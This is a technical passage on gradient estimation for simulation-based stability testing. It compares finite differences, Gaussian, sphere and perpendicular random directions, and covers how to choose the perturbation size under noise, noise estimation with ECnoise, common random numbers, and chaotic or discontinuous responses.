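Dropping L(x) from the one-sided formulas is a bad idea in practice, because the variance of the estimate then grows without limit as h shrinks. The average of the estimate doesn't change, since L(x)u/h averages to zero, but averaging that term out would take very many directions. In the two-state example L(x)/h is 0.59, more than ten times the length of the gradient.

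In *On the Convergence and Complexity of the Stochastic Central Finite-Difference Based Gradient Estimation Methods*, Bollapragada and Karamanli (2025) express five methods as a scaling factor times the sum of q(u)u. The methods are central differences, Gaussian smoothing, sphere smoothing, and two that use randomly chosen axes and randomly oriented perpendicular directions, respectively. The factor is 1 for central differences, 1/N for Gaussian smoothing and n/N for the other three. One routine can therefore implement all five, and a tester can switch between them without rewriting the search.

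### How many random directions replace a full gradient

A linear objective, L(x) = a·x, shows how much error comes from the random directions alone. Its gradient is the vector a everywhere, and every slope q(u) equals a·u exactly for any h, so finite differences add no error. One term of the Gaussian estimate is (a·u)u, and its average over all u is a.

To find its spread, rotate the axes so that a lies along the first one. The squared length of the term is then |a|² u₁²(u₁² + u₂² + … + uₙ²). For standard normal numbers the mean of u₁⁴ is 3 and the mean of each u₁²uⱼ² is 1, so the mean squared length is (n + 2)|a|². Subtracting |a|², the squared length of the mean, gives a mean squared error of (n + 1)|a|² for one direction. Averaging N independent directions divides it by N. The typical relative error, measured as a root mean square, is

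√((n + 1)/N).

Reaching a typical error of 50% therefore takes N = 4(n + 1) directions, which is 20 for n = 4 and about 4,000 for n = 1,000. Finite differences need n directions, so 4 and 1,000 in these cases, plus the shared run from x, and have no error on this objective.

The 50% figure comes from a convergence result that Berahas and colleagues cite for a line search, a method that adjusts its step length by trial. The result requires an error below 50% with sufficiently high probability. An error below 100% guarantees only that the estimate points uphill. In 10,000 simulated estimates for a linear function with n = 32, the error with a single Gaussian direction was never below 100%. With 128 directions, it was below 50% about half the time, as the formula predicts.

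Their theorems give much larger numbers. For Gaussian smoothing, an error of at most θ with probability 1 − δ is certain if N is at least

36n/(δθ²) + (3n + 24)/(16δ).

For θ = 0.5 and δ = 0.1 this is about 5,800 directions for n = 4 and 1.44 million for n = 1,000, some 360 times the 4,000 in the linear case. The proof shows where the factor of 360 comes from:

- A factor of 10 comes from Chebyshev's inequality, which holds for every distribution with a given variance and so assumes the worst one. It puts 1/δ into the bound. Berahas and colleagues themselves call this dependence too pessimistic.
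- A factor of 3 comes from splitting each slope into a linear part, a curvature part and a noise part and bounding the three separately.
- Another factor of 3 comes from the variance matrix. On a linear objective, the average of (a·u)²uu' has the value 3|a|² along the gradient and |a|² in every other direction, and the proof uses 3|a|² for all of them.
- The last factor, 4, simplifies a term that equals 4 at n = 4 but is only 1.07 at n = 1,000. Their unsimplified bound for n = 1,000 is accordingly about 386,000.

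For sphere smoothing, each term of the sum has a maximum size, so a sharper inequality applies and log((n + 1)/δ) replaces 1/δ. At n = 1,000 and δ = 0.1, this hardly helps because the logarithm is 9.2 and 1/δ is 10. The bound is about 937,000 directions. For 99% certainty (δ = 0.01), the logarithm rises only to 11.5, while 1/δ rises to 100.

These bounds are guarantees for any objective with limited curvature and are unsuitable for planning a test. Berahas and colleagues also prove a lower limit for the linear case, which is about 1,470 directions for n = 1,000 and 90% certainty. Their measurements suggest that 4n to 8n directions is realistic. They compared estimates with true gradients at 5,330 points on 69 standard noise-free test functions. At h = 0.00001, forward differences had an error below 50% at 95% of the points. Gaussian smoothing reached that accuracy at 6% of the points with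 n directions, 50% with 4n and 84% with 8n. For sphere smoothing, the figures were 12%, 67% and 94%.

Part of this error comes from averaging and can be avoided. Suppose the tester has measured the slopes along n Gaussian directions. Solving the linear equations for the gradient gives the interpolation estimate, whose error shrinks with h when there is no noise. Averaging the slopes instead multiplies that estimate by the matrix Q'Q/n, which equals the identity only on average, so an error remains however small h is. A tester with slopes along n or more random directions should therefore solve for the gradient, using least squares if there are more than n, after checking that the equations are well conditioned.

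### Choosing better random directions

If the tester can try only a few random directions, their distribution matters. *Revisiting Zeroth-Order Optimization* (Ma and Huang, 2025) compares distributions scaled so that the estimate is correct on average. It gives two conditions, either of which is enough to minimize the error as h tends to zero. The first is that all directions have the same length. Points on a sphere, vectors of ±1 and randomly chosen axes meet this condition, but Gaussian vectors do not, because their length varies. On a linear objective, replacing Gaussian directions with ones of equal length lowers the squared relative error from (n + 1)/N to (n − 1)/N. This is a reduction of two thirds for two coordinates, but only 0.2% for a thousand.

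This also explains much of the comparison in *Theoretical Study and Comparison of SPSA and RDSA Algorithms with Different Perturbations*, which found that simultaneous perturbation with ±1 generally outperforms Gaussian random directions. Dividing by ±1 is the same as multiplying by it, so the two methods differ only in the distribution of the perturbations. On one noisy test function, the mean squared error after 5,000 steps was 0.00041 with ±1 and 0.00057 with Gaussian directions. On another, the difference was not statistically significant. Vectors of ±1 are easy to generate and no worse than the alternatives on a linear objective, so they are a sensible default.

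Making the directions perpendicular to each other helps more. With N perpendicular directions in random orientation, the estimate is the projection of the gradient onto the space they span, multiplied by n/N. On a linear objective the squared relative error is then

(n − N)/N,

compared with (n − 1)/N for independent directions of equal length. Bollapragada and Karamanli derive the same expression for randomly chosen axes. The improvement depends on how much of the space the directions cover. With N = n/3 the typical error is 18% lower than for independent directions, with N = n/2 it is 29% lower, and with N = n it is zero. With 5 directions in 500 dimensions it is less than 1% lower, because independent random directions are then almost perpendicular anyway.

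| Estimator | Runs | Squared relative error on a linear objective | Directions for a typical error of 50%, n = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| forward differences | n + 1 | 0 | 1,000 (no error) |
| central differences | 2n | 0 | 1,000 (no error) |
| linear interpolation | n + 1 | 0 | 1,000 (no error) |
| simultaneous perturbation, averaged over N vectors | 2N | (n − 1)/N | 3,996 |
| Gaussian smoothing | N + 1 or 2N | (n + 1)/N | 4,004 |
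| sphere smoothing | N + 1 or 2N | (n − 1)/N | 3,996 |
| N perpendicular random directions | N + 1 or 2N | (n − N)/N | 800 |

Rando, Molinari and colleagues (2025), in *A Structured Tour of Optimization with Finite Differences*, observed this pattern in experiments on three synthetic functions with 500 variables. Perpendicular directions gave consistently more accurate gradients than independent ones from about n/3 directions upwards. Most ways of generating perpendicular directions took about as long as drawing independent ones. A general matrix factorisation took longer, but the extra time matters little when each simulator run takes seconds.

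The error is also minimal under Ma and Huang's second condition, which is that every direction has the same absolute slope, so that (a·u)² is constant. The estimate's component along the true gradient is then exactly right, and all the error is perpendicular to the gradient. The total error is the same as for directions of equal length.

The tester is trying to find a, so Ma and Huang first use half the directions to estimate it roughly. They then shift the other half so that their slopes along the rough estimate are equal in size, and average the two results. In tests with 16 variables, they counted error only in entries where the true gradient was not close to zero. On a quadratic function, the method beat the standard ones once it used more than 32 directions. Forward differences need only 17 runs to find all 16 entries, so a stability test of that size gains nothing from the method.

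Aligned directions are more promising where full gradients are impractical to compute. When Ma and Huang fine-tuned a language model with 1.3 billion parameters for sentiment classification, aligned directions outperformed Gaussian and spherical ones with only two directions per step.

### Do random directions help a search?

Finite differences are clearly better for estimating a single gradient. But a search takes many steps, and errors in one step may cancel those in the next. For the same number of runs, a hundred rough steps using random directions may therefore make more progress than one accurate step using finite differences.

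Scheinberg (2022), in *Finite Difference Gradient Approximation*, argues that it is unclear whether randomised estimators have any advantage inside an optimisation method, and that the evidence points against this, at least in a general setting. She leaves open whether they are clearly better in some particular setting, and asks for one to be shown.

In *Zeroth order optimization with orthogonal random directions*, Kozak, Molinari and colleagues analyse a method that uses ℓ perpendicular random directions and ℓ + 1 runs per step. Their results require the step size to stay below a limit proportional to ℓ/(λn), where λ bounds how fast the gradient can change and n is the number of dimensions. In a thousand dimensions, using one direction therefore permits a step only a thousandth as large as using all thousand.

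For a class of objectives in which the gradient is large wherever the value is far from optimal, they show that each step can shrink the expected distance to the optimal value by a factor of 1 − γℓ/(2λn), where γ is a constant of the objective. The number of steps needed is thus proportional to n/ℓ. Multiplying by ℓ + 1 runs per step gives a total proportional to

(ℓ + 1)n/ℓ = n + n/ℓ.

For n = 1,000, this is 2,000 runs with one direction, 1,100 with ten and 1,001 with a thousand. By this measure, steps that use fewer directions need up to twice as many runs for the same progress. Because the calculation uses a worst-case guarantee, it shows that random directions have no general advantage, but they could still have one on a particular plant.

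Experiments by Rando and colleagues support this. They gave each method 10,000 evaluations for a function of 500 variables, enough for at most 19 steps with full gradients. A search using two directions per step could take far more steps, but it made less progress than one using more directions. On some functions, though, 250 directions did slightly better than the full gradient's 500, because the search could take about twice as many steps.

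In another experiment, they searched for small changes to 100 handwritten digits that would make a network misclassify them. With two directions per step and 30,000 evaluations, no search came close enough to the best known result to count as a success. With n/3 or more directions per step, perpendicular directions worked better than independent ones.

**Low effective dimension.** The factor n in the worst case comes from assuming that the objective is equally curved in all n directions. Few test objectives are. Let λ be the largest curvature at x and τ the sum of the curvatures over all n principal directions, all counted as positive. To second order, a step of size α along the exact gradient g gains at least

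α|g|² − ½α²λ|g|²,

and the best α gives a gain of |g|²/(2λ). A step along one Gaussian estimate (g·u)u gains, on average, at least

α|g|² − ½α²(τ + 2λ)|g|²,

whose best value is |g|²/(2(τ + 2λ)). The guaranteed gain per step is therefore smaller by a factor of τ/λ + 2. With equal curvature in all directions this is n + 2. If only r directions are curved, it is at most r + 2, however large n is.

In stability testing, random steps can need far fewer runs than forward differences. Suppose the pendulum has a torque disturbance at each of 500 steps, and the test objective is the squared length of its final state, which has two entries. If the final state responded linearly to the torques, the objective would be curved in at most two of the 500 directions. Matching the guaranteed gain of one forward-difference step would then take at most four random steps. Each random step uses two runs, so this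 is at most 8 runs, compared with 501 for the forward-difference step.

A real pendulum is less favourable because the sine, the motor's limit and the network all make the response nonlinear, which adds curvature in other directions. The tester must also find a suitable step size without knowing τ. A simpler way to exploit the same property is to describe the torque with a few control points and use forward differences.

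Low effective dimension may also explain why Spall and Cristion trained their network about as well with simultaneous perturbation as with two-sided differences, using far fewer measurements. That result is hard to reconcile with needing measurements in proportion to the number of weights. However, they did not measure the curvature, and noise in their measurements may also have reduced the difference between the two methods.

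The runs for one gradient are independent and can be done in parallel, so a tester with n + 1 processors gets forward differences in the time of a single run. Random steps then save no time, because a pair of runs takes just as long and leaves the other processors idle.

With fewer processors, random directions let the tester use every processor in each round. With 500 coordinates and 64 processors, a full gradient takes 501 runs, or eight rounds. The tester can instead take a step after every round, using 63 random perpendicular directions and the run from x. Under Kozak and colleagues' limit, each of these steps can be only about an eighth as long, so the two methods are about equally fast in the worst case. When the effective dimension is low, stepping after every round is faster.

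Simultaneous perturbation seems to have a large advantage when runs contain random noise. Suppose the noise is independent across runs, with standard deviation s. Central differences use 2n runs, and the noise adds ns²/(2h²) to the squared error. Averaging n simultaneous perturbation estimates also takes 2n runs, but the noise adds only s²/(2h²).

The advantage disappears when both methods move the point the same distance. Simultaneous perturbation changes every coordinate by h, which moves the point a distance of h√n, while a central difference moves it by h. If central differences also use a distance of h√n, their noise error is s²/(2h²) as well, and simultaneous perturbation still has the additional error from its random directions. However, simultaneous perturbation can take a first step after two runs, which helps when noise makes every gradient unreliable and the search has to average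 over many steps anyway.

Berahas and colleagues repeated their comparison at 5,330 points, adding random noise of up to 0.0001 to each value. Central differences, at the best of four perturbation sizes, had an error below 50% at 91% of the points. Two-sided sphere smoothing also reached 91%, but it used 8n directions and so needed eight times as many runs. A tester with that many runs could instead repeat the central differences eight times and average them.

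In many simulators, the tester can remove much of the noise by using the same random numbers in both runs of a pair, as Bollapragada and Karamanli do. A gust of simulated wind, for example, then hits both runs at the same time with the same strength, and much of its effect cancels in the difference. Bollapragada and Karamanli divide the remaining error into three parts, which come from the noise, the choice of directions and the finite size of h. The part from the choice of directions is zero for central differences.

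**Escaping from poor maxima.** The best evidence that randomness itself can help comes from reinforcement learning. Berahas and colleagues trained controllers on simulated tasks and found that forward differences did poorly on some of them. They attribute this to the search getting stuck at local optima, which some randomness helps it escape. Linear interpolation along randomly rotated perpendicular directions did best in these tests, ahead of Gaussian smoothing. It takes n + 1 runs, so the tester can have both randomness and an accurate gradient without more runs than forward differences.

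### Which estimator to use

The tester should use finite differences when the search has up to a few dozen coordinates. Almost all searches over starting states and plant parameters are this small, as are searches over disturbances with a handful of control points. Forward differences are accurate enough for most steps. Central differences are worth the extra runs when the gradient becomes small or a forward step fails to raise the objective. If the search keeps stopping at the same poor maximum, the tester can try randomly rotating the axes, which requires no additional runs.

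With hundreds of coordinates, the full gradient is still the best choice if all n + 1 runs fit into one or two parallel rounds. Otherwise, the tester can divide the total run budget by n + 1 to get the number of full gradients it allows. If that number is below about 20, the results of Rando and colleagues suggest using between n/3 and n/2 perpendicular directions per step. The exact threshold will vary from plant to plant, so a short trial of both options is better than relying on the number 20.

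When there are thousands of coordinates or more, reducing their number first is usually best, for instance by describing a disturbance with control points. If that would exclude the failures of interest, the tester can use as many perpendicular directions as there are processors or, with only two processors, pairs of runs with ±1 perturbations. This works well only if the objective has a low effective dimension. The tester can check by doubling the number of directions, retuning the step size and comparing the progress per run. If the objective improves about as much per run as before, using few directions does little to slow progress.

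When runs are noisy, the tester should first use the same random numbers in all the runs that a gradient compares, then switch from one-sided to two-sided slopes, and only then repeat runs. Noise affects the order of these steps more than it affects the choice of estimator, but simultaneous perturbation becomes attractive when the tester can't control the noise and a single set of 2n runs would use much of the budget.

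## Setting the perturbation size when the simulator is noisy

Every estimator divides the difference between two runs by h, so a small h magnifies any error in the outcomes. The two-state example shows how much this matters. Suppose the simulator rounds the test objective to six decimals, an error of at most 0.0000005. At x = (0.3, 0.3) with T = 2, the first entry of the gradient is 0.0446, and forward differences give these estimates of it:

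| h | Estimate | Error from curvature | Largest possible error from rounding |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 0.0505 | 0.0059 | 0.00005 |
| 0.01 | 0.0474 | 0.0028 | 0.0001 |
| 0.005 | 0.0460 | 0.0013 | 0.0002 |
| 0.0025 | 0.0452 | 0.0007 | 0.0004 |
| 0.001 | 0.0450 | 0.0003 | 0.001 |
| 0.0005 | 0.0440 | 0.0001 | 0.002 |
| 0.0001 | 0.0400 | 0.00003 | 0.01 |
| 0.00001 | 0 | 0.000003 | 0.1 |

The best estimates come from the middle rows of the table. In the last row, both runs round to the same number, so the estimate is zero and a search would stop.

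### Where the noise comes from

Noise here means any error in the outcome that changes irregularly when the input changes slightly. A simulator can be noisy in this sense even if it always returns the same outcome for the same input. Wild and Moré, in *Optimal Finite Difference Derivatives of Noisy, Iterative Simulations*, list rounding, discretisation, equation solvers and adaptive techniques among the causes.

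In a closed loop, the integrator is often the main source of noise. An adaptive integrator chooses its time steps to keep its estimated error below a tolerance. Two almost identical starting states may therefore need different numbers of steps, and this alone makes their outcomes differ. An integrator with fixed steps also makes errors, but these usually vary smoothly with the input and mostly cancel when one outcome is subtracted from the other. Switching to fixed steps can therefore help more than tightening the tolerance.

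Rounding errors start at about the sixteenth digit in double precision and the seventh in single precision, which many networks use, but an unstable loop can amplify them over a long run. Moré also lists changes of computer or software library and highly concurrent algorithms as sources of noise. Parallel hardware may add the same numbers in a different order each time, which changes the rounding.

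Rendered images change in jumps. If each colour has 256 brightness levels, a very small turn of the pendulum may change no pixels, and a slightly larger turn may change several at once. A tester can freely remove integrator noise, but should keep the pixel rounding if the real camera also rounds, because the rounding is then part of the loop under test.

Randomness in the controller or the environment adds a different kind of noise. Some controllers draw each action from a probability distribution, and a simulator may add random gusts of wind or sensor errors. Two runs from the same start then differ unless they use the same random numbers.

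### Measuring the noise with a few nearby runs

The outcomes of neighbouring runs differ because of the noise and because the objective itself changes. In *Estimating Computational Noise*, Moré and Wild (2010) separate the two with an algorithm called ECnoise. It takes runs at equally spaced points on a line and subtracts each outcome from the next one. It then does the same with the differences, and so on. If the points are close together, the smooth part shrinks rapidly with each round, while the noise does not. After k rounds, the estimated standard deviation σₖ of the noise follows from

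σₖ² = (k!)²/(2k)! × the mean of the squared k-th differences.

The factor in front is 1/2, 1/6 and 1/20 for k = 1, 2 and 3. It corrects for the noise that accumulates from subtracting noisy numbers.

Moré and Wild demonstrate this on the function cos t + sin t with random noise of standard deviation 0.001, using seven points 0.01 apart. The first differences are all close to 0.01, because they mostly measure the slope, and they give σ₁ = 0.0067. The second differences are 0.00215, 0.00233, −0.00335, −0.00030 and 0.00114. The mean of their squares is 0.0000045. A sixth of that is 0.00000076, and its square root is σ₂ = 0.00087. The next two estimates are 0.00074 and 0.00073.

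ECnoise accepts the first σₖ that agrees with the next two to within a factor of four, provided the k-th differences also change sign. Here it accepts σ₂. On a noisy quadratic function, its estimate was off by more than a factor of four in 0.31% of trials with six runs in addition to the one at the base point, and in 0.01% with eight additional runs.

The theory assumes random noise, but Moré and Wild found that the method also works for deterministic programs if it uses about nine points, spaced closer together. It can fail if the sample misses a rare jump. In one of their tests, an equation solver needed an extra iteration in about 8% of runs. Nine runs had only a 53% chance of including both cases, compared with 99.6% for 65 runs. An adaptive integrator can cause the same problem, so the tester should record the number of steps in each run and check that the sample includes the usual variation.

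When runs take a lot of computation, the tester will want to reuse old ones, but these are rarely equally spaced. Menickelly (2024), in *Estimating Computational Noise on Parametric Curves*, questions whether the points need such a restrictive arrangement. Argonne National Laboratory's download page for the code, *Estimating Computational Noise*, includes a version for unequally spaced points along a line.

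The formulas for h below use a bound ε on the noise rather than a standard deviation. For uniformly distributed noise, the bound is √3 times the standard deviation. Normally distributed noise has no bound, but 99.7% of values fall within three standard deviations of the mean.

### Balancing curvature against noise

Let λ bound the second derivatives of the test objective and κ the third derivatives. A forward difference has a curvature error of at most λh/2 in each entry. Each of its two outcomes is off by at most ε, so the noise adds at most 2ε/h. Over n entries, the length of the error vector is at most √n times the sum:

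forward: √n λh/2 + 2√n ε/h

central: √n κh²/6 + √n ε/h

The noise term is only half as large for central differences because they divide by 2h. Berahas and colleagues prove both bounds. In each, the first term grows with h and the second shrinks. The two terms are equal at

forward: h = 2√(ε/λ)

central: h = (6ε/κ)^(1/3)

For forward differences, this h also minimizes the bound. For central differences, the bound is smallest at h = (3ε/κ)^(1/3), where it is only about 5% lower.

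Take four coordinates, a noise bound of ε = 0.000001, λ = 10 and κ = 100:

| | Forward | Central |
|---|---|---|
| perturbation size h | 0.00063 | 0.0039 |
| runs | 5 | 8 |
| error from curvature, at most | 0.0063 | 0.0005 |
| error from noise, at most | 0.0063 | 0.0005 |
| total error, at most | 0.013 | 0.001 |

Three more runs make the bound about twelve times smaller, partly because central differences can use a larger h. Moré and Wild (2010), in *Estimating Derivatives of Noisy Simulations*, show that this advantage depends on the noise level. The error of forward differences is proportional to the square root of the noise level, and the error of central differences is proportional to the noise level raised to the power 2/3. Ignoring constants, central differences are ten times more accurate at a noise level of 10⁻⁶ and a hundred times more accurate at 10⁻¹².

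Software defaults can be far from these values. According to *Adaptive Finite-Difference Interval Estimation for Noisy Derivative-Free Optimization* (Shi, Xie and colleagues, 2021), a common choice is the square root of the machine precision times the larger of 1 and |x|. In double precision, this is about 0.000000015 for |x| up to 1. That suits a function whose only errors come from rounding, but in the example with four coordinates, the error could be as large as about 270.

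The best h depends on ε and λ, which the tester knows only roughly, but this does little harm. If h is twice or half the best value, the bound for forward differences rises by only 25%. If h is off by a factor of ten, the bound is five times as large. An error of a factor of four in ε changes h by a factor of two, so ECnoise is accurate enough. When in doubt, the tester should choose the larger h, because Moré and Wild show that with independent random noise, the squared error varies less from one estimate to the next as h grows.

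If the gradient is too short, no h can guarantee a small enough relative error. To guarantee a relative error of at most θ with forward differences, the gradient's length must be at least 2√(nλε)/θ. In the example with four coordinates and θ = 50%, this limit is 0.025, compared with 0.0019 for central differences. Berahas and colleagues point out that a search may stop making progress below this limit, and that overestimating ε or λ when setting h makes it stall earlier.

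Long horizons run into this limit because they shrink the gradient. In the two-state example at (0.4, 0.2), the first entry of the gradient is 0.148 at T = 2. With noise of up to 0.000001, a forward difference at the best h is off by at most 2.4%. At T = 5 the entry is 0.0004, and the same noise can cause an error of about half that value. A tester who needs the long horizon can reduce the error by switching to central differences or making the simulator less noisy.

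### Coordinates with different units

A single h for all coordinates makes sense only if equal changes in the coordinates are comparable. If a tester measures an angle in degrees instead of radians, a step of 0.001 becomes 57 times smaller, and the noise error relative to the slope becomes 57 times larger. The default that scales the step by the larger of 1 and |x| has the same weakness. It suits a position of a few metres, but it gives a friction coefficient of 0.001 the same step as a coefficient of 1.

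The simplest remedy is to divide each coordinate by a typical value, such as half the width of its allowed range, and use one h for all the scaled coordinates. Moré and Wild describe a similar, popular rule that uses a vector of typical values. The search should also take its steps in the scaled coordinates, because rescaling changes the direction of steepest ascent.

Scaling by range doesn't equalise the curvature. In the two-state example at (0.4, 0.2), both coordinates have the same units, but the second derivative is 3.2 along the first axis and 0.26 along the second. With ε = 0.000001, the best forward steps are 0.0011 and 0.0039. A common h of 0.002 is within a factor of two of both, so separate values are unnecessary here. Separate values become worthwhile when the curvatures differ by a factor of a hundred or more, because the best steps then differ by a factor of at least ten.

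### Finding h automatically

Shi and colleagues adjust h without estimating λ. For one coordinate with unit vector e, they compute the ratio

r = |L(x + 4he) − 4L(x + he) + 3L(x)| / (8ε).

The value and slope of L cancel in the numerator, which leaves 6h² times the second derivative, plus noise. The noise can change r by at most 1. At the best forward step r is about 3, and the method accepts any r between 1.5 and 6. If r is below this range, the method treats h as too small and multiplies it by four. If r is above the range, it treats h as too large and divides it by four. Once it has found one h that is too small and one that is too large, it tries their midpoint.

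With ε = 0.000001 and a second derivative of 10, the method starts at h = 0.00115. If we ignore noise, the ratio r is 10 there, so h is too large. At 0.00029 the ratio is 0.6, so h is too small. At the midpoint, 0.00072, the ratio is 3.9 and the method stops, close to the best value of 0.00063. This takes six runs, two of which are also used for the forward difference. By the derivation of Shi and colleagues, the accepted h lies between 0.41 and 1.53 times the best value, which raises the error bound by at most 43%.

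For central differences, they use

r = |L(x + 3he) − 3L(x + he) + 3L(x − he) − L(x − 3he)| / (8ε),

which is also about 3 at the best h.

Moré and Wild instead estimate the second derivative from one run on each side of x and use it in a formula for h. This takes two to four additional runs. They accept the estimate if the second difference is at least a hundred times the noise and neither of the two outcomes differs from L(x) by more than about 10%. On 116 test problems with equation solvers, they found a reliable second derivative for 100, and the rest were mostly the noisiest problems. For those 100, the chosen h generally gave about two more correct digits than steps a hundred times larger or smaller.

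Shi and colleagues argue that the first trial step is a poor choice when the noise is large. They also note that adding a large constant to the objective can make the 10% condition hold without changing the slope. This matters in stability testing because a tester can add a constant to a robustness value without changing the search. The ratio r avoids both problems but may need more runs.

Either way, choosing h for four coordinates can take more runs than estimating the gradient. Moré and Wild expect their estimates to remain valid in a fairly large neighbourhood, so the tester can keep the same h for many steps and choose it again after a large move or when the search stalls.

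### Random runs: repeats and common random numbers

A single run that doesn't return to equilibrium refutes the claim that every run does, whatever random numbers it used. The tester can therefore fix the seed, which determines all the random numbers in a run, and search as if the loop were deterministic. If the search finds no such run, the tester can repeat it with other seeds. The tester needs to average over runs when the claim is about the average outcome, or when the tester can't control the randomness, as in hardware experiments.

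**Independent repeats** are inefficient. Suppose each outcome has independent noise with standard deviation s. The mean squared error of a forward difference in one coordinate is then about

λ²h²/4 + 2s²/h²,

where λ is now the second derivative itself. The best h is 1.68√(s/λ), and the typical error at this h is proportional to √s. Averaging m repeats reduces s by a factor of √m, so the error falls as m^(−1/4). For central differences, where the error is proportional to s^(2/3), it falls as m^(−1/3). One more correct digit therefore takes 10,000 times as many repeats with forward differences and 1,000 times as many with central differences.

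The best h also shrinks, as m^(−1/4) and m^(−1/6) respectively. If the tester keeps h fixed, the error levels off at the curvature error as the number of repeats grows.

These rates leave out a constant factor, which depends on the noise and the curvature. In *Near-Oracle Robustification of Finite-Difference Stochastic Gradient Estimators via Cheap Pilot Calibration*, Li, Lam and Peng (2026) simulated a queue and estimated how the customers' total time in the system depends on the arrival rate. None of the three fixed perturbation sizes they tried worked well at all arrival rates. They therefore use a small part of the budget to roughly estimate the noise and the third derivative, and set h for the remaining runs from these estimates. They prove that for large budgets the error is almost the same as if the best h had been known from the start.

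**Common random numbers** help much more. Both runs in a pair use the same seed, and the tester averages the slopes over m seeds. As h shrinks, the slope for each seed approaches a derivative, so its variance stays bounded if the response is smooth. *A Min-Max Gradient Search Method for Constrained Simulation Optimization* (2026) contrasts this with independent randomness, where the variance can become very large at a small h. With common random numbers, the tester can make h so small that the curvature error is negligible. The remaining error falls as m^(−1/2), so each additional digit of accuracy takes 100 times as many pairs.

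In the earlier loop, x(t+1) = 0.9 x(t), the outcome is the square of the state after ten steps. If a random push with standard deviation 0.1 is added at each step, the average outcome still has a slope of 0.243 at x(0) = 1. With h = 0.01, a central difference from one pair of runs has a standard deviation of 11.6 if the pushes are independent, and 0.15 if both runs receive the same pushes. Reducing the standard deviation to 10% of the slope means averaging about 230,000 pairs with independent pushes, but only 38 with shared pushes. A larger h would narrow this gap without adding curvature error here, because the outcome is quadratic, but with most objectives it would add that error.

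For this to work, each source of randomness needs its own stream of random numbers. If wind and sensor errors share a stream, an extra draw for the wind in one run shifts all later sensor errors in that run, and the two runs no longer match.

If each run only records success or failure, common random numbers help less. Two runs with the same seed usually agree, and the probability that they differ is roughly proportional to h. When they do differ, the estimated slope is about 1/(2h), so its variance is proportional to 1/h. *Reliability Sensitivity with Response Gradient* (2025) describes this problem and attributes many surprisingly wrong results to it. If h is chosen to balance this variance against the curvature error, the total error falls as m^(−2/5), the rate that *Geometry, Energy and Sensitivity in Stochastic Proton Dynamics* (2025) states for central differences. A continuous outcome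 such as the final distance avoids the problem, as long as it doesn't jump.

**Adaptive sample sizes** save runs early in a search. Bollapragada and Karamanli keep h constant and choose the number of seeds so that the sampling variance of the gradient is at most θ² times the gradient's squared length. In the loop with random pushes, θ = 50% requires two pairs where the slope is 0.243. It would require about 150 pairs if the slope fell to a tenth of that and the variance stayed the same. The tester can estimate the variance from the slopes already measured and add seeds until the condition holds. More seeds don't reduce the curvature error, so the tester can expect the search only to get near a maximum.

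Chen (2020), in *Unbiased Gradient Simulation for Zeroth-Order Optimization*, removes the curvature error on average. The method adds a correction, [q(hₖ₊₁) − q(hₖ)]/pₖ, to the slope q(h₁), where the hₖ shrink towards zero and the program picks k at random with probability pₖ. Averaged over k, the correction equals the exact slope minus q(h₁). Each estimate takes four runs with the same seed.

Chen also states that with a suitable choice of h the number of steps doesn't grow with the number of coordinates, n. The proof assumes that the variance of an estimate from one random direction is at most a fixed multiple of the squared gradient. For a linear objective the variance is n − 1 times the squared gradient, so this part of the result does not hold. The method seems to offer little benefit in stability testing. If the runs share a seed and the response is smooth, the tester can simply reduce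 h. With any other noise, the very small values of h that the method sometimes picks would magnify the noise.

### Signs of a bad h

A few symptoms in the recorded runs reveal a bad perturbation size without any knowledge of ε or λ. These suggest that h is too small:

- Some differences are exactly zero, although a larger step changes the outcome.
- The estimate changes sign or size irregularly when h or x changes slightly.
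- Repeating the estimate with other seeds gives very different gradients.

And these suggest that it is too large:

- The slopes from x to x + h and from x − h to x differ by much more than the noise can explain.
- The estimate drifts steadily in one direction as h grows.
- A short step along the estimated gradient lowers the objective.

The most useful check is to re-estimate the slope along one direction with h halved and doubled, which takes two extra runs for a forward difference. If curvature causes most of the error, the estimate changes about twice as much from h to 2h as from h/2 to h, or about four times as much with central differences. If noise causes most of the error, the change from h/2 to h is usually larger. If both changes are small compared with the slope, h is fine.

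For forward differences, the change in the estimate when h doubles also approximates the curvature error at h. In the table of rounded outcomes, the estimate rises by 0.0014 between h = 0.005 and h = 0.01, close to the curvature error of 0.0013 at h = 0.005. For central differences, the change is about three times the error at h.

Halving and doubling h may not be enough if the first guess is far off. *Geometry, Energy and Sensitivity in Stochastic Proton Dynamics* compares steps of 10%, 0.55% and 0.01% of a parameter's value. The largest step gave a smooth curve that clearly underestimated the sensitivity, and noise dominated at the smallest step. Only the middle step came close to the reference. A tester starting on a new simulator should try a few values of h that differ by factors of ten, then halve and double the best one.

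## Chaotic, discontinuous and flat responses

An accurate gradient can still mislead a search because it describes the outcome only near the current input, and the next step may go far beyond that. This happens when neighbouring runs separate exponentially or when the outcome jumps from one run to the next. A search also has trouble when all runs converge quickly, because the gradient is then close to zero.

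The tester can often identify the cause by taking the two runs already made to compute a finite difference and plotting the distance between their states over time on a logarithmic scale. A steady rise indicates a control loop that is sensitive to small changes, a sudden jump indicates a contact or a switch, and a steady fall means that the outcome will soon depend very little on the starting state.

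### Runs that separate exponentially

In a sensitive loop, a small distance h between two states grows to about h exp(λt) after t seconds, where λ is now a growth rate, not a curvature. The formula holds only while the distance is small enough for the loop to respond in proportion to it. If this linear range ends at 0.1, with λ = 1 per second and h = 10⁻⁶, the distance reaches the limit after about 11.5 seconds. With a longer horizon, the tester subtracts two practically unrelated outcomes and divides by h, which multiplies their difference by a million.

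Making h ten times smaller adds only 2.3 seconds before the perturbation outgrows the linear range. Rounding errors grow at the same rate, so errors of 10⁻¹⁶ in double precision reach the limit of the linear range after 34.5 seconds, and errors of 10⁻⁷ in single precision reach it after 13.8 seconds.

Even an exact derivative doesn't help a search whose steps are too large. At 11.5 seconds, the derivative can be about 100,000 and correct, but it predicts the outcome only for changes to the start of up to a millionth. It is therefore no use to a search that moves the start by 0.01.

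In *Do Differentiable Simulators Give Better Policy Gradients?*, Suh, Simchowitz and colleagues (2022) compared two estimates of the average slope of the final cost for a double pendulum, a standard chaotic system, with random starting positions. One estimate averaged exact derivatives and the other used only outcomes. As the horizon grew, the variance of the exact derivatives overtook that of the estimate from outcomes.

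Repeated contact can have a similar effect. Shu and colleagues simulated a chain of masses and springs bouncing between two walls, and changed the launch velocity by about one part in a million. Between 40 and 1,300 steps, the spread of the gradients grew about seventyfold. With only one wall, the chain bounced once and the spread did not grow. They caution that this does not prove chaos, because they did not measure a growth rate for the states.

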